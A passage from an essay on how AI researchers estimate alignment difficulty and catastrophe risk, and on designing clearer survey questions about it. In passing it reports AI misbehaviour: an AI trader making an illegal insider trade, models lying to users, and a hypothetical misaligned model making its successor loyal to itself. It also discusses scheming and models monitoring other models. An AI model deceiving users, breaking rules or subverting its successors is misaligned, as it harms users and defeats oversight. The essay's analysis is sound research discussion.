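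Dalrymple admits that most of his evidence comes from his own long conversations with models, and says "I can't even transfer the evidence" to anyone else. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), Gabriel Alfour objected that models regularly lie to him and that their answers to moral questions depend heavily on the prompt. Alfour also thinks they amplify parts of a user's personality, and said he had expected talking to them to restore Dalrymple's confidence. Dalrymple agreed that models often deceive their users, and compared them to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in the exam.

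An estimate also depends on which outcomes it covers. By July, Dalrymple put his "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, below 5%. But he also thinks biological humans will inevitably lose power over time, which he doesn't consider necessarily bad, and he opposes humans keeping control of the distant future. The AI Impacts question about extinction also counted "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so someone who shared all of Dalrymple's predictions might have to answer it with a number far above 5%.

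Dalrymple's remaining risk also extends beyond alignment. Four of his five dangers are catastrophic misuse of biology, a military first strike, conflict between two coalitions of AI systems, and competition for land between solar farms and food production. Only the other danger, that he may be wrong about models' wisdom, directly concerns his optimism about alignment.

Finally, his estimate includes a forecast of the conditions in which AI systems will operate. Until 2025 he was working on ways to contain dangerous AI and assumed that countries would agree to use them. He now thinks such an agreement is unachievable and expects some rogue AI systems, but also a larger coalition of good ones to restrain them. He gives the example of 20 AI systems working together, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of defecting on a given day. A majority would almost never defect at once, provided the systems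 don't share a flaw.

His view of language models has therefore changed. But the fall from 40–50% also reflects changes in the kind of AI he expects and how he expects people to use it, so it doesn't measure how much easier he thinks alignment has become.

### Garriga-Alonso's reasons for leaving

Adrià Garriga-Alonso didn't publish estimates from before and after he left alignment work, so there is no numerical change to break down. He gave his reasons for leaving in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, where he says he is fairly but not fully convinced. His main claim is that AI systems are already beginning to do what their developers intend, which is a narrower question than whether humanity survives.

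An older theory held that training a system harder on imperfect rewards would give it the wrong goals. Garriga-Alonso observes that developers have trained models harder and the models have mostly become better at following intentions. He discusses a test in which an AI trader, under pressure from its managers, made an illegal trade using inside information. He thinks the model was guessing what the managers wanted, because it almost never made such trades when its instructions strongly discouraged them. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector based on its internal activity, and its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%.

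He then considers the objection that today's models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He replies that they are also too weak to hide such a plan in their written reasoning, and that nobody has seen them scheming to take over. That reply is less convincing now, because newer models can solve much harder problems without writing down their reasoning.

Garriga-Alonso's optimism depends on other people continuing the work. He told Evan Hubinger that Anthropic's researchers should carry on, and that if everyone quit "we'd be in terrible shape". By contrast, Dalrymple's January estimate assumed no further progress. Both men now think alignment is fairly easy, but they assume very different amounts of future effort. Garriga-Alonso could be right that one more researcher doing speculative work would achieve little, even if the field as a whole is essential.

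Hubinger agreed that current efforts were working, but disagreed that people can safely fail many times. He argued that a misaligned model can be dangerous even if it can't take over the world, because developers will use it to help build its successor. It could make the successor loyal to itself and leave the takeover to a more capable system. That would break the chain Garriga-Alonso relies on, in which each aligned model helps align the next.

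*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* makes explicit a change in which AI systems are being judged. Its author says that most of their trust in current models comes from the models' lack of ability, since they couldn't seize power if they tried. The essay counts it as good news that the first AI systems to transform the economy may also be "really dumb" in many ways. One reader replied that most of the danger comes from the superintelligences that would follow a few years later. The author agreed that the good news makes controlling early systems and using them for alignment research more promising, but doesn't mean alignment will solve itself.

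A lower estimate of difficulty can still be worrying. *How hard a problem is alignment* also reports growing optimism over about five years, because of the nature of language models and progress in aligning them, but still expresses doubt that people will finish the work in time.

These are also the views of a few people. In February 2026, a month after Dalrymple's revision, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey about existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

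By September, the news had shifted from optimism to alarm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that followed a post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post received more than 110 million views, and many people learned for the first time that researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Researchers had been debating such odds for years, and the January and September headlines featured different people, so the shift in coverage doesn't show that experts had suddenly become more frightened.

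### Better aligned but further from safe enough

Comparisons over time can also make a real improvement look like a decline. In March 2026, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, drew invented curves to express his intuitions in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. One line shows how well aligned models are as they become more capable, and a steeper one shows how well aligned they need to be as the stakes rise.

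When a reader asked what scale the vertical axis used, Barak answered that the error rate should fall by some factor with each tenfold increase in capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the error rate needs to fall tenfold at each step but falls only threefold. After three steps it would be 27 times lower than at the start instead of 1,000 times lower, which is about 37 times too high. Models would look much better on old tasks while falling further behind what new tasks require.

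Barak considers it very good news that alignment is still improving even though people can no longer reliably supervise models at scale. He thinks this is possible because models show little sign of scheming or collusion, so developers can use models to monitor other models. Unlike Jan Leike, he doesn't expect an automated researcher to take over the problem soon. He expects progress to take many rounds of experiments, while companies use AI for increasingly high-stakes work.

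Barak's critics mainly objected that he was describing misalignment that people can detect. Companies keep training away the bad behaviour they find, so their models will look better over time whether or not hidden problems remain. Barak accepted that the measurements are uncertain but thought hidden misalignment must be limited, and noted that people also see improvement in everyday use. One critic answered that everyday use can miss hidden problems too. If the critics are right, even an unchanged test can show improvement that isn't real.

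Another reader doubted that a low rate of scheming is reassuring. To scheme, a model may need to have bad goals, resist correction, get past its safeguards and understand its own situation well enough to plan, all at once. Multiplying the probabilities of these four conditions gives a rough rate of scheming. If three of them rise from 10% to 90% while the fourth stays at zero, the rate stays at zero. If the fourth then rises to 50%, the rate jumps to about 36%. The danger could therefore grow while the rate stays flat, and researchers would need to track each condition separately to see it.

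Some of the argument was about the word "misaligned". Barak used it to mean that a model fails to follow the intent of its instructions. One critic called current systems catastrophically misaligned because he thought they would cause a catastrophe if people let them improve themselves far beyond their present abilities and then gave them control over the future. Another reader objected that this was very different from being catastrophically misaligned now. Barak could accept that distinction and still disagree with the critic about whether a model's good behaviour today is evidence of what it would do with that much power.

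## How can the question be asked so that answers can be compared?

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose under uncertainty, have a test for whether a question is clear enough to answer. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past, present and future but has no expertise or judgement. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it at once, without having to ask what it means. Ronald Howard described this clarity test in *Decision Analysis* (1988).

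The SmartOrg textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) gives the example of asking what production costs will be in 2010. Even a clairvoyant would have to ask whether to use today's dollars or 2010 dollars, and whether to include depreciation and fixed costs. Few questions are clear enough at the first attempt for a clairvoyant to answer without asking for clarification. A vague question does the most damage when someone compares answers from different people, which is the purpose of surveys of AI researchers.

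### Repairing the question in stages

"How hard is alignment?" fails the test because the clairvoyant would have to ask which system it refers to. "How hard is it to align a human-level AI?" is only slightly better, because the clairvoyant would then have to ask which tasks the system can do at a human level.

It helps to describe the system by what it can do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* compares two companies' thresholds for AI that can do AI research. Anthropic's is the ability to do the whole job of a remote junior researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's is that people have used the system to make AI development substantially faster than in the past. The clairvoyant could come close to applying Anthropic's threshold by looking at the system's work. DeepMind's threshold also depends on how people use the system, so it mixes capability with setting.

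The question could now be "How hard is it to align a system that can do all the work of a junior AI researcher?" The clairvoyant would next ask what the system is allowed to do and who checks its work. The answer might be that the system works for a month at a time without anyone approving its actions.

The remaining problem is the word "hard", since no fact about the future can determine whether alignment is hard. We can replace the word with the probability of a specific harm within a specific time, and ask "How likely is it that such systems, used this way, will kill at least a million people within five years?" People who define "alignment" differently can all answer this question because it doesn't contain the word.

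The question also has to specify how much safety work respondents should assume. Otherwise one may assume a huge research effort and another almost none.

### A specimen set of questions

The following questions cover the four kinds of system in the first section's worked example.

> Assume that developers devote a tenth of their research staff and computing power to safety. System H does at least as well as a typical skilled professional on 90% of a fixed list of 500 tasks in research, engineering and business. System S does better than the best professional on 90% of the same tasks. The professionals work without AI, and scores depend on how the work turned out. A system is "supervised" if a qualified person reads and approves every action before it takes effect. It is "autonomous" if it works for up to a month between checks, with internet access and money to spend. This gives four cases: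 (1) System H, supervised; (2) System H, autonomous; (3) System S, supervised; and (4) System S, autonomous. In each case, suppose that companies start running 100,000 copies of the system for reasons unrelated to how safe it is. What is the probability that within five years the copies kill at least a million people by acting in ways that neither their developers nor their users intended? What is the highest probability of this harm that you would accept in return for the benefits of using the system? How likely is it that companies will be running 100,000 copies in this way by the end of 2035?

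Question 6 separates forecasts of what companies will do from beliefs about danger, because a respondent may think autonomous copies of System S would be extremely dangerous but expect nobody to run them before 2035.

The wording still isn't perfect. Even a clairvoyant would need judgement to decide whether a developer "intended" an action, so the survey would need a rule for doubtful cases, such as the verdict of a named panel. And if companies never run System S under supervision, nobody will be able to check whose answer to question 3 was best.

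Respondents estimate the residual risk, R, and not directly the required effort, D. Researchers could learn about D by repeating the first four questions and asking respondents to assume ten times as much safety work. If a respondent's answer for autonomous copies of System S falls from 30% to 3%, that person thinks more work would help a lot. If it falls only to 28%, they think something other than money and staff is missing. John Wentworth, for example, might want to know whether anyone understands alignment in principle, which would require a separate question.

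A journalist with time for one question can use a shorter version: "How likely is it that AI systems better than any expert, working on their own, will kill a million people within five years of companies starting to use them?"

### Risk and threshold as separate answers

If the question asks for a probability, each reader can apply their own threshold for acceptable risk. Asking whether each system is "aligned enough" would be quicker, but a yes or no answer combines the risk a person expects with the risk they would accept, and a reader can't separate the two.

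Answers that use words such as "unlikely" are hard to compare, because people mean different probabilities by them. SmartOrg describes informal exercises in which senior executives assigned probability ranges to such words. In any group of moderate size, some people's ranges for the same word didn't overlap. One person might use "unlikely" for a chance of 20% to 30%, and another for less than 5%. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy told reviewers of a report on AI risk that it preferred even rough probabilities to words such as "plausible".

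The threshold needs its own question because it depends on what people value as well as what they know. For example, a government official and a venture capitalist might accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation differently. This example comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction. The report recommends finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, which a single yes-or-no answer can't show.

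The table gives invented answers from four people. The last column is the highest risk each would accept in any of the four cases.

| Respondent | "How hard is alignment?" | System they pictured | H, supervised | H, autonomous | S, supervised | S, autonomous | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Easy | H, supervised | 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 30% | 1% |
| Ben | Hard | S, autonomous | 0.1% | 3% | 5% | 30% | 1% |
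| Chloe | Easy | S, autonomous | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Dev | Easy | S, autonomous | 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 30% | 35% |

Ana and Ben gave opposite answers to the vague question, but they agree almost completely about the four cases. They would also make the same decision in each case, allowing only supervised copies of System H.

Ben and Chloe disagree in substance. They pictured the same system and would accept the same risk, but Ben's estimate is 60 times Chloe's. They would have to discuss the evidence, and might still disagree afterwards. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI risk.

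A pollster using only the vague question would also have missed the disagreement between Ana and Chloe, who both said "easy". Dev expects the same risks as Ana but would accept a far higher level of risk. His limit is extreme, though Charles Jones's economic model gives the same figure for the acceptable risk of extinction if risk aversion is close to 1. Better evidence about AI might not bring Dev and Ben closer to agreement, because they already agree about how dangerous System S is.

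### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, specified far more than most surveys do. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

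He then divided the risk from such systems by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put nearly the same questions to a group of superforecasters.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
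| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways, in the situations they actually meet, is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
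| All six | About 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's total is the product of his six figures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Only the third premise is directly about how hard alignment is. The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that alignment would be much harder, but their estimate of the total risk was a fifth of his because they were more confident that people would prevent or contain the damage. Comparing only the totals would wrongly suggest that they expected alignment to be easier than he did.

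Estimates for each premise can also show where people with the same total disagree. Two of the people who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy arrived at 2%. One gave a 10% chance that the systems would be feasible by 2070, while the other gave 90% but thought a trillion dollars of damage unlikely even if alignment proved hard. If the systems are feasible, the first reviewer's answers imply a 17% chance that humanity loses power, and the second's imply about 4%.

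In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. His note doesn't give new figures for the premises. Even making the first premise certain would raise the product only to 8%, so expecting powerful AI sooner can't account for the whole change unless he was also counting more scenarios that don't fit the six premises.

Carlsmith's premises still don't fully pass the clarity test, and he says they aren't precise enough for a prediction market. A clairvoyant could tell whether damage had reached a trillion dollars, but would have to ask how much harder counts as "much harder". His definition of the systems also sets no upper limit on capability, so it covers both a system slightly better than the best scientists and a superintelligence.

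The superforecasters' estimates varied with the system and date in question. They gave an 80% chance that Carlsmith's systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200.

### When respondents use their own definitions

Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises: the systems become feasible, alignment is much harder than building attractive but misaligned systems, and misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe. His figures were 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI answered 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

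Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's because his figures are 1.3 times as high for feasibility, 2.7 times for alignment and 4.75 times for catastrophe, and these ratios multiply. They disagree a good deal about alignment, but even more about what happens once misaligned systems are in use.

Soares wrote that part of this gap might exist because he was using his own, broader idea of which AI systems are worth worrying about. He also suspected that Carlsmith's definition left out systems that defer to people. Carlsmith replied that a perfect butler makes plans and understands the world, so it would fit his definition.

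That exchange cleared up one misunderstanding, but people filling in a survey can't write to its designers. The survey could instead describe a few examples, such as the butler, and ask respondents whether each one fits the definition. Anyone who gets an example wrong could read an explanation before giving probabilities.

Soares also objected that long chains of premises tend to produce low overall probabilities, a danger Carlsmith had acknowledged. If people are reluctant to give any premise more than 80%, a chain of three can reach at most 51%, and a chain of six at most 26%. People may also estimate later premises without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. In a world where misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, a further loss of control should seem much more likely than it does today.

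Carlsmith restated the argument with fewer premises, and also as reasons why things would go well. He got about the same answer each time, but he had deliberately kept his figures consistent, so this is only weak evidence that the wording doesn't matter. A survey could test this better by randomly assigning people different versions. The direct questions in the specimen avoid long chains of premises, but respondents may overlook some of the steps that a catastrophe requires.

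### Greenblatt's estimate and political will

Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of misalignment risk depends on how hard people try to reduce it. According to Transformer, he has written that political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety work could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional estimates of this kind. A government that is told an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether any particular policy would change that chance. If Greenblatt also gives a higher figure for a world with little political will, the gap between his two figures shows how much difference he thinks political will makes.

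Estimates by political will can also separate beliefs about alignment from beliefs about politics. Suppose two people both accept 7% for a world that tries hard and 40% for a world that doesn't. The 40% is invented and isn't Greenblatt's. If one of them thinks there is an 80% chance that the world will try hard, their overall estimate is

0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 40% = 13.6%.

If the second person puts that chance at 10%, their overall estimate is 36.7%. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that the second person thinks alignment is harder, but the two people disagree only about politics.

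The condition is also vague, because a clairvoyant would need to know how much coordination and investment Greenblatt means. A survey could specify, for example, a treaty that the United States and China enforce, and the share of computing power that companies must devote to safety. The 7% forecast also isn't tied to a capability level or deployment setting, so it applies to whatever systems people end up building.

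### Conditions that affect each other

More capable systems will usually do different work. Companies may give a superhuman system more freedom because it is more useful, or less because it frightens them. Some respondents will therefore find a case such as supervised use of System S unrealistic, and may replace it with a more plausible one without saying so. They can record that doubt in Question 6 instead of letting it change their risk estimate.

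A harder problem is that the decision to use a system is evidence about its safety. Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers will find good alignment methods. Autonomous copies of System S carry a 2% risk with those methods and a 40% risk without them. If companies ran the copies whether or not developers had found the methods, the overall risk would be 21%.

Now suppose that companies always run the copies when they have good methods, but only a quarter of the time when they don't. Among the futures in which the copies are running, four in five have good methods. The risk given that companies run them is then

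0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6%.

Two people with identical beliefs could therefore answer 21% and 9.6%, depending on whether they took the decision to run the copies as a sign of safety. The specimen includes the words "for reasons unrelated to how safe it is" to prevent this. Those words make the answers comparable, but they describe companies as more reckless than they probably will be. A survey that wants a forecast should instead ask about the risk if companies decide, by their usual process, to run the system.

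Similarly, governments may coordinate only after a frightening accident, so a world with plenty of political will could be one where alignment has turned out to be hard.

### Tired respondents and unfamiliar systems

The specimen requires 12 numbers, which is a lot for a survey that also covers other subjects. One participant in an earlier forecasting tournament recalled that it was tedious to keep rewording the same scepticism for slightly different questions about existential risk, and said it felt rather like a push poll, a survey designed to plant an idea.

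Asking each person a random subset of the questions can shorten each respondent's survey. AI Impacts put most of its questions to a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of respondents. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of those who started the 2023 survey reached the last page.

Each respondent could judge just two of the four cases. There are six possible pairs, so with 1,200 respondents, 200 would judge each pair and 600 would judge each case. Researchers could then compare one person's answers across two cases, which they couldn't do if everyone judged only one. Telling respondents that many experts expect no catastrophe might make the survey feel less like a push poll, though it could lower their answers.

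Few respondents will have thought about supervised superhuman systems before, and some will invent a number on the spot. The survey should let them say that they don't know. It could also ask how much thought they had given each case, and repeat some questions a few weeks later. Answers that change greatly in that time probably don't reflect a settled belief, though people with settled beliefs may still be bad at judging systems that don't exist yet.

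### Numbers that look too exact

A respondent who writes "5%" may mean only that the risk is small but worth worrying about. Carlsmith acknowledged that his own central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for every premise, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%.

Respondents could give a low and a high figure as well as a best guess, and whoever reports the results could group them into broad bands. The bands would still separate an answer of 0.1% from one of 30%, but they might not separate 5% from 7%, and probably shouldn't.

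The answer format needs testing too, because some people find it hard to express very small chances as percentages. In the experiment where estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million, respondents answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents made this mistake, since someone who meant one in a million but felt they had to give a whole percentage would probably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. A new survey could check by randomly assigning half its respondents to each format.

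Averages can also add false precision. A group's estimates for separate premises needn't multiply to its estimate for all of them together. For example, multiplying the superforecasters' group estimates for Carlsmith's six premises gives 0.2%, but their estimate for all six together was 1%. Researchers should therefore calculate each person's overall probability before combining the answers.

### Definitions that age and older surveys

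Capability definitions go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, and that test questions have leaked into training data. If the 500 tasks in the specimen were public, a system might pass because its developers had trained it on them. Researchers could publish some of the tasks as examples and keep the rest secret.

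The human standard can also shift, because in a few years it may be hard to find professionals who are used to working without AI. Researchers should therefore record how well people do on the tasks now, and keep using that record. When a definition has to change, they can give half the respondents the old wording and half the new wording for one round, then compare the answers to see how much the change matters.

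Results from a completely new survey would also be hard to compare with earlier ones. AI Impacts can report trends because it has kept its questions almost identical since 2016, apart from small edits to task descriptions that had become inaccurate. Replacing its question on the difficulty of alignment would end the only series of answers on the subject that goes back that far.

It would be better to keep the old item and put it before the four cases, so that reading the cases can't influence the answer. Respondents could then say which case was closest to what they had pictured. After two rounds, researchers could separate a change of belief from a change in the systems people picture. They still couldn't do this for the 2016 answers, because nobody recorded what those respondents had in mind.
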